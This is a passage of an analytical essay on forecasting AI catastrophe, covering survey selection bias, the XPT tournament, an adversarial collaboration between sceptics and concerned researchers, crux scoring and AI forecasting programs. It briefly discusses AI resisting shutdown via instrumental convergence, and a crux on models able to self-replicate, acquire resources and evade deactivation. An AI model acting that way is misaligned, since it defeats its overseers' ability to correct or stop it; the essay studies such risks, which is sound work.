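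The predictions were few and made over more than a decade, and Grace called the sorting quick and imprecise. The AGI researchers' median of 2033 also looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2015, so they may have been both unusually optimistic and closer to the truth.

Collecting public statements adds another bias because, according to AI Impacts, optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Surveys avoid this bias only if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

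### Who answers a survey?

The 2023 expert survey mentioned earlier, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the researchers its organisers reached. The organisers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, tried to keep people from choosing to take part because of their opinions by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and paying respondents $50.

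They also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. The shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the extinction estimates, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia. Seniority also made little difference to views about extremely bad outcomes.

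But this check can't show what the non-respondents believed. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the figure for respondents were 45%, but only 20% of non-respondents would have said the same, the figure for all researchers would be 24%.

Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if these were the most worried people in the sample, removing them would only move the median to what had been the 45th percentile. A small group of committed campaigners therefore can't have produced the main results, but the results could still have been affected if interested people were slightly more likely to respond.

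A better check would be for a future survey to randomly offer some people much more money than others. Offering $50 raised the response rate substantially in the survey's pilot, so the better-paid group would include more people who were reluctant to answer. If the two groups had the same opinions, there would be less reason to worry that people who never answer think differently.

### Does studying the danger make people worry?

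Specialists may also be worried because of what they have learned. Doctors are more convinced than most people that smoking is dangerous, probably because of their medical training rather than because people who dislike smoke are more likely to become doctors.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out, about a similar result, that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Their figures for that result conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more about AI's social impacts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, which would make the group's median higher than 10%, but another table gives a median of only 5% for such people. It is therefore unclear how strongly thinking about the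 subject is linked to more pessimistic forecasts.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, about 10% of those he contacted. The least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Studying the arguments might well make people more concerned, but selection would produce the same pattern, because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about AI safety. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning itself. The sample included at most ten safety researchers,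 most of them from one fellowship that had presumably attracted people who already cared about the subject.

Researchers who entered AI long ago provide a more useful clue, because they can't have chosen the field out of today's fears or excitement. Respondents to the 2023 survey with at least 20 years in their field had chosen it by 2003, when few people were worried about AI and progress was much slower. Still, 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is hard to explain by selection into the field. Among all respondents, the share was 58%. The lower figure for the longest-serving researchers could mean that experience reassures people, that worried researchers left, or that the older generation always saw things differently.

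The XPT included specialists who had chosen to study dangers other than AI. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report it.

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |

The nuclear and biological specialists hadn't chosen to work on AI, yet their estimate was about five times the superforecasters' and fairly close to the AI experts'. Selection into AI can't explain that. But these specialists had chosen to study disasters, so they may worry more about disasters of every kind. The groups were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median (0.5% to 10%) includes the medians of both other groups of experts.

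### The case of philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion has a similar problem, and more data on it. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists three earlier surveys that compared specialists with other philosophers.

| Year of survey report | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| 2016 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
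| 2017 | 60.5% | 15% |

The essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if anyone counts as an expert on God's existence, it is philosophers of religion, not philosophers in general. These specialists are much more religious than their colleagues, but this doesn't show that the arguments convinced them, because most of the believers already believed when they entered the field. When De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion how they had come to the subject and how their beliefs had changed, 44% gave their upbringing or religious identity as a reason for choosing it. Seventeen had lost their religious belief over time and 13 had gained one. These changes nearly cancelled out, so they can't explain why specialists are more religious.

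It is harder to say which way the arguments move people. About a third of the atheists and agnostics were former believers, while only 13% of the theists were former atheists or agnostics, but far more people started out as believers, so more of them could change sides. De Cruz's figures imply that about 86 of those who are now theists, atheists or agnostics started as believers, and 12 (14%) stopped believing. About 32 started as nonbelievers, and 11 (34%) became theists. Counted this way, the nonbelievers were more likely to change their minds. Neither figure includes people who changed their minds and then left the subject.

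### Following people before and after they enter

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing modern AI before they began to warn that it could endanger civilisation. Fear of AI didn't draw them into the field, so selection on fear can't explain their views. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, puts the chance of such a catastrophe at effectively zero. To learn from researchers who changed their minds, we would need to know how many AI researchers started out worried about AI, how many didn't, and what share of each group later switched. We can't work that out from a list of well-known names, because the news covers famous researchers who become alarmed, not those who stay calm.

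A few forecasters have left records of what they predicted and when. As late as 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo didn't expect AI to match top experts until about 2070, so an early belief that such AI was imminent can't have drawn him to the subject. But he may not be typical.

Large surveys could follow many more people, but so far their respondents have mostly been new each time. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only about 6% of the respondents to the 2022 researcher survey had also answered in 2016. Researchers could instead survey several thousand computer science students before they choose a speciality, then again every two years, including those who leave AI. If future safety specialists were already much more worried than their classmates at 20, selection would explain much of the later gap. If their views diverged only after they entered the field, something about the work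 must have changed their minds.

A lottery would give a clearer answer. Some AI safety fellowships presumably have more qualified applicants than places, and they could choose among them at random. Most applicants would probably already be worried about AI, but the winners and losers should be equally worried on average. If the winners were more worried than the losers two years later, the fellowship must have had an effect. The lottery wouldn't show whether the winners had learned something true or had just adopted their colleagues' views.

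It would also be worth asking people who came to AI safety by accident, such as an engineer whose company moved her onto a safety team because it needed her skills, or a student whose supervisor changed subject. If such people end up as worried as colleagues who sought out the work, selection on prior beliefs probably matters little.

### Headcounts and arguments

An outsider should learn little from finding that nearly every AI safety specialist thinks AI is dangerous, because she would expect most of them to think so whether or not it was. She would learn more from a survey of people who entered AI for unrelated reasons, even if a smaller share of them thought AI was dangerous.

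A specialist's argument can be sound however the specialist came to believe it. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A sceptic can look for a flaw in this reasoning, or test whether AI models resist being shut down, without knowing anything about the people who proposed it. Arguments from people with financial motives can be checked in the same way.

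Selection can still affect which arguments people develop. Worried researchers will probably spend more time looking for ways AI could go wrong than for reasons it won't, and they may be too easy on arguments they agree with. De Cruz cites studies in which theists were more impressed by arguments for God's existence and atheists by arguments against it. Before accepting an argument about AI risk, a reader should therefore find out how capable people who wanted it to be wrong have responded to it.

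### Superforecasters are selected too

Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy. This is a much better method than letting forecasters choose themselves, but it can also favour certain beliefs. Suppose that 10% of the events in a tournament happen. Someone who always says 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), and someone who always says 25% gets 0.11, so the organisers would pick the first. Now suppose that AI progress speeds up and 40% of the events in the next set of questions happen. The first forecaster would score 0.33 and the second 0.26, so the tournament would have picked the one better suited to a slowly changing world.

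Superforecasters' caution about change may have served them better on geopolitical questions than it does on AI. That caution isn't permanent, since good superforecasters don't give the same answer every time, and they have raised their expectations of AI considerably since 2025. Career moves can filter the group further. If a superforecaster becomes very worried about AI and joins a safety organisation, researchers may count her as a safety specialist in later studies, and the remaining superforecasters will look less worried.

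Randomly chosen members of the public avoid most of these problems, but few of them know much about AI. AI Impacts compares experts with an imaginary group of random people who became well informed. Researchers could try to create such a group by paying a random sample of adults to study AI for several months and recording their forecasts before and after. This would be expensive, many people would decline, and the result would depend heavily on who chose the teachers and the reading list.

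## What happens when experts and forecasters work together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought AI researchers and superforecasters together to debate the long-term risks of AI, first for four months and then for two. Both times, the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. Each group should be able to learn from the other if AI researchers know things that superforecasters don't, and superforecasters are better at turning evidence into probabilities.

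### Four months of debate

The XPT was partly a contest in persuasion. The organisers told potential recruits in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and subject experts would work in teams and write explanations meant to change other people's views. Participants then forecast, argued and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers could not check in 2022 whether forecasts about 2100 were right, so they experimented with bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

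The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts are AI experts in the first two rows and all of the tournament's experts in the last two.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
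| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The debates changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If each group had considered the other just as well informed and just as good at forecasting as itself, both might have moved to the midpoint between their odds of extinction from AI, a probability of about 1.1%. The experts would have cut their estimate by almost two-thirds, and the superforecasters would have nearly tripled theirs.

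*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a forecast about the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them. As support, it notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

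Participants mostly blamed the format. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and their team felt like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%, according to one commenter), which removed many of the people who might have informed the superforecasters.

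Other critics questioned how well the participants knew the subject. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and thought a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

Estimates of such small probabilities may also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this. The effect wouldn't necessarily explain the gap between the two groups, but it is a reason not to take 3% or 0.38% too literally.

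### A second attempt

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with only 22 people and much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%.

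The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The new format addressed most of the complaints about the XPT. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. A moderator usually joined them. The sceptics read about AI risk beforehand and could question specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

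Over the two months, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change came from the news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to pay attention to AI. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the response of policymakers or the public as the reason.

Each side could describe the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that people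 would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

The way the institute chose participants also made agreement unlikely. The sceptics had already taken part in the XPT's debates and still put the risk below 1%, so their group excluded anyone those debates had persuaded. The result is good evidence that committed opponents are hard to persuade, but weaker evidence about undecided people.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies that showed when each side was right, but nobody can run such a study now to test forecasts about the year 2100.

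### How to score a crux

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what they believed about the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, almost all of which would resolve by 2030. They then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the best and spent about an hour on each of four.

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change the forecast. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

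Rosenberg and colleagues' score for a crux is equivalent to the improvement Alice should expect in her log score from learning the answer. If her beliefs are right, her expected log score on the catastrophe question is −0.500, using natural logarithms. Knowing the answer to the crux would raise it to −0.490, and knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would raise it to zero. The crux therefore gives her about 2% of the information she lacks, which is about as much as the concerned group's best cruxes gave its median member.

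A second score measures how much a crux should narrow the disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows how a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, said they would respond.

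| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%. With that probability, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On their logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which they report as 1.2 points.

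By her own probabilities, Yael would expect the gap to still average 22.7 points after the question resolves, because a sensible forecaster can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. By Blake's probabilities, it should shrink to 20.9 points. Blake can expect this crux to narrow the gap only because the two disagree about what METR will find.

### What could change their minds by 2030?

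The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them. Most of the expected convergence came from the possibility that METR would not find them, which would make the concerned participants slightly less worried.

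For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. That second question made no difference to the median sceptic, and its answer would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Participants may have assumed that only strong new evidence would change the minds of people whose reasoning they trusted, and they probably weren't planning to copy their peers.

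The next items on the concerned group's list were a war between major powers, the METR question and a theoretical solution to the AI alignment problem. The sceptics were more interested in whether technology capable of causing extinction was coming, and whether an AI would influence an election on its own initiative.

Some popular subjects of debate turned out not to matter. The median member of each group wouldn't change their estimate at all if US economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, if the government required companies to test AI before deploying it, or if AI wrote both published review articles and best-selling apps. Better forecasts of AI's near-term economic effects would therefore do little to settle this argument.

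Nobody should have expected a single question to close most of the gap. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their current estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, and 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The project also asked about each crux separately, so nobody forecast what they would believe after several surprises together, which might change their minds much more.

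People may also be poor at predicting how they will react. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate was 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When participants spent an hour on much the same question, the median was 17%. Concerned participants also didn't expect to change their estimates much in response to particular policies, but some did during the project.

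The METR question can't be answered "no" until the end of 2030, though it could be answered "yes" sooner. METR's 2026 report on Anthropic addressed a different question, how fast AI was speeding up research. This year's AI proofs may already have settled a lesser crux, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, depending on its exact terms. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. But the answer should have little effect on either group's estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median would be 20% if AI succeeded and 23.75% if it didn't, and the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

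*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes this project as better than most at explaining the reasoning behind its forecasts, but says the cruxes still didn't help its author form a better picture of AI. I think this complaint is fair, because a list of questions whose answers would change someone's mind doesn't explain why they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a related project, in which AI experts looked for informative questions by linking possible events in a branching diagram.

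### Beyond the next decade

The two groups agreed more about the distant future than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The table gives median estimates, so its columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

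| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people long after AI could do most cognitive work, and that robots would take longer to develop. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

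Besides disagreeing about timing, the concerned participants thought it much more likely than the sceptics did that AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, and that it would be able to kill everyone. The groups still disagreed widely when the question allowed for many survivors. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

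The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the chance of a catastrophe. Across both groups, ten people thought it would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control powerful AI.

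These disagreements reflected a more general one about how to predict unprecedented events. Sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while the concerned group tended to think that many things would have to go right for people to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance. If extinction requires all five, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Two people could therefore agree about the chance of every step and still reach opposite conclusions because they treat different outcomes as the default.

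One reader of the institute's summary argued that a long theoretical argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This seems too harsh, because those people earned their records on short-run questions. But the burden of proof probably lies with those who expect a sharp break from history, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would persuade them more than theory would.

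### Combining forecasts without agreement

Combining forecasts can be useful even when the forecasters disagree. On the XPT's short-run questions, taking the median improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants. At least on those questions, combining many people's forecasts mattered more than choosing which kind of person to ask.

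A mixed panel can do better still if its members make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the average forecast of 80 people had an expected squared error of 0.0105, of which 0.01 came from an error they all shared. If all 80 were AI researchers, half of them could be replaced with superforecasters whose errors are the same size but whose shared error is independent of the researchers'. The shared part would then fall to 0.005, and the total to 0.0055.

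The two groups' errors about AI are unlikely to be that independent, because both have usually expected too little progress. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the total would be 0.0095, only about 10% better than the researchers alone. A mixed panel can also do worse than the more accurate group alone. In the XPT, the experts gave the actual MATH result a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, so averaging the two gives about 15%, which is lower than the experts' own forecast.

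Discussion can correct factual errors, which averaging can't. The superforecasters seem to have overlooked Minerva's MATH score early in the XPT, and an AI researcher could have pointed it out. Forecasters could also have helped the virologists who expected 30% of novices to succeed in the laboratory without AI, by asking how often beginners had managed similar work. The panel should collect private forecasts first, though, because people who talk beforehand may share the same mistake.

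The recommendation that AI experts and forecasters work together is still mostly untested. Everyone in the XPT went through the same process, so its results can't show whether debate made the AI forecasts more accurate. To find out, researchers could randomly assign AI experts and superforecasters to mixed panels, separate panels or no discussion at all, then compare their scores on short-run questions. In the same study, they could give half of the AI experts calibration training to test Steinhardt's hopeful guess that a little training would help them. Training and teamwork improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, but its questions were mostly political.

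One XPT participant suggested teams of three to five people, and thought experts should answer only the questions they knew something about. Both ideas would be easy to test. AI companies have also used outside forecasters. OpenAI hired some when preparing GPT-4, and Google DeepMind hired some from a group called the Swift Centre. These forecasters may well have had useful discussions with the companies' experts, but very little of the reasoning is public.

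### AI programs as a third kind of forecaster

AI forecasting programs could also join these panels, and they are much cheaper than people. By July 2026, some had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked one from a company called Cassi AI highest among them. This program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and asks several language models for forecasts, then uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final answer. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no model had done before.

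Metaculus's summer 2026 contest between people and programs ended in a statistical tie. Both forecast at the same time, so Good Judgment's objection that the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024 doesn't apply. The gap had already nearly closed in the spring, when Metaculus had 173 programs forecast on 297 questions. Some top superforecasters were no longer confident of winning, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

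Even an equally accurate program may add little to a panel, though. When GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, and Good Judgment asks whether today's best programs also follow the market. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI program matched the market on US interest rates by relying heavily on market prices. If the people on a panel can already see those prices, a program that follows them will add almost nothing.

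These programs may be especially bad at forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That miss fits the pattern of earlier benchmark forecasts, though a single miss could be bad luck. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may well have learned people's mistakes about AI too.

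AI programs could be more useful for exploring cruxes. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, which is far too many for a person to consider but not for a program. But when the institute tested AI programs about a year before Alexander wrote, they were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the programs were gradually improving at conditional forecasts but were still worse than the best superforecasters. The institute is also testing programs on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

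None of this tests whether AI programs can forecast decades ahead. Researchers could test that without waiting by training a model only on text written before 2005, then asking it about 2025. They would have to keep later knowledge out of both the training text and their choice of questions, which would be difficult. Even if the model did well, the test would only cover 20 years in which AGI did not arrive, so the model could still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.
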